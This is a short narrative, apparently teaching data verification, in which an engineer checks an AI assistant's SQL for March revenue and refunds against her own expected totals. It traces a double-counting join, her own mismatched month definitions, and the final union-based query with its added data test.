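The revenue figure in the first draft is less than 1% too high, so she would probably not have noticed a problem from that figure alone. Before she asks the assistant for an explanation, she writes down her own. There are ten extra rows, so perhaps ten orders had two refunds each and appear twice. She counts the refunds per order and finds ten such orders, worth $100 each, which accounts for the extra $1,000. She tells the assistant to add up the refunds for each order before the join, and it produces the second draft.

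The refund total is still $200 short. The engineer guesses that the query has lost some refunds, so she shows the assistant her expected total and asks it to list every March refund that isn't in the table. There are two, of $100 each, both for orders placed in February. The assistant's code has done what she asked, but her expected total was inconsistent because it combined orders placed in March with refunds paid in March.

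She asks finance whether a refund should count in the month of the sale or the month of the refund, and gives both results, $176,000 and $175,800. Finance chooses the month of the refund. A table with one row per March order has no place for a refund on a February order, so the grain has to change. Each row will now be either a sale or a refund. She writes down a new expectation of 2,062 rows, for 2,000 sales and 62 refunds, and a total of $175,800. The assistant's third draft no longer needs a join:

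```sql
select order_id, order_date as entry_date, order_total as amount
from paid_orders
union all
select order_id, refund_date, -amount
from refunds
```

It returns 2,062 rows and $175,800 for March. She adds a data test that compares each month's refunds with the payment provider's total. She writes in her notes that she explained the first difference correctly and the second one wrongly.
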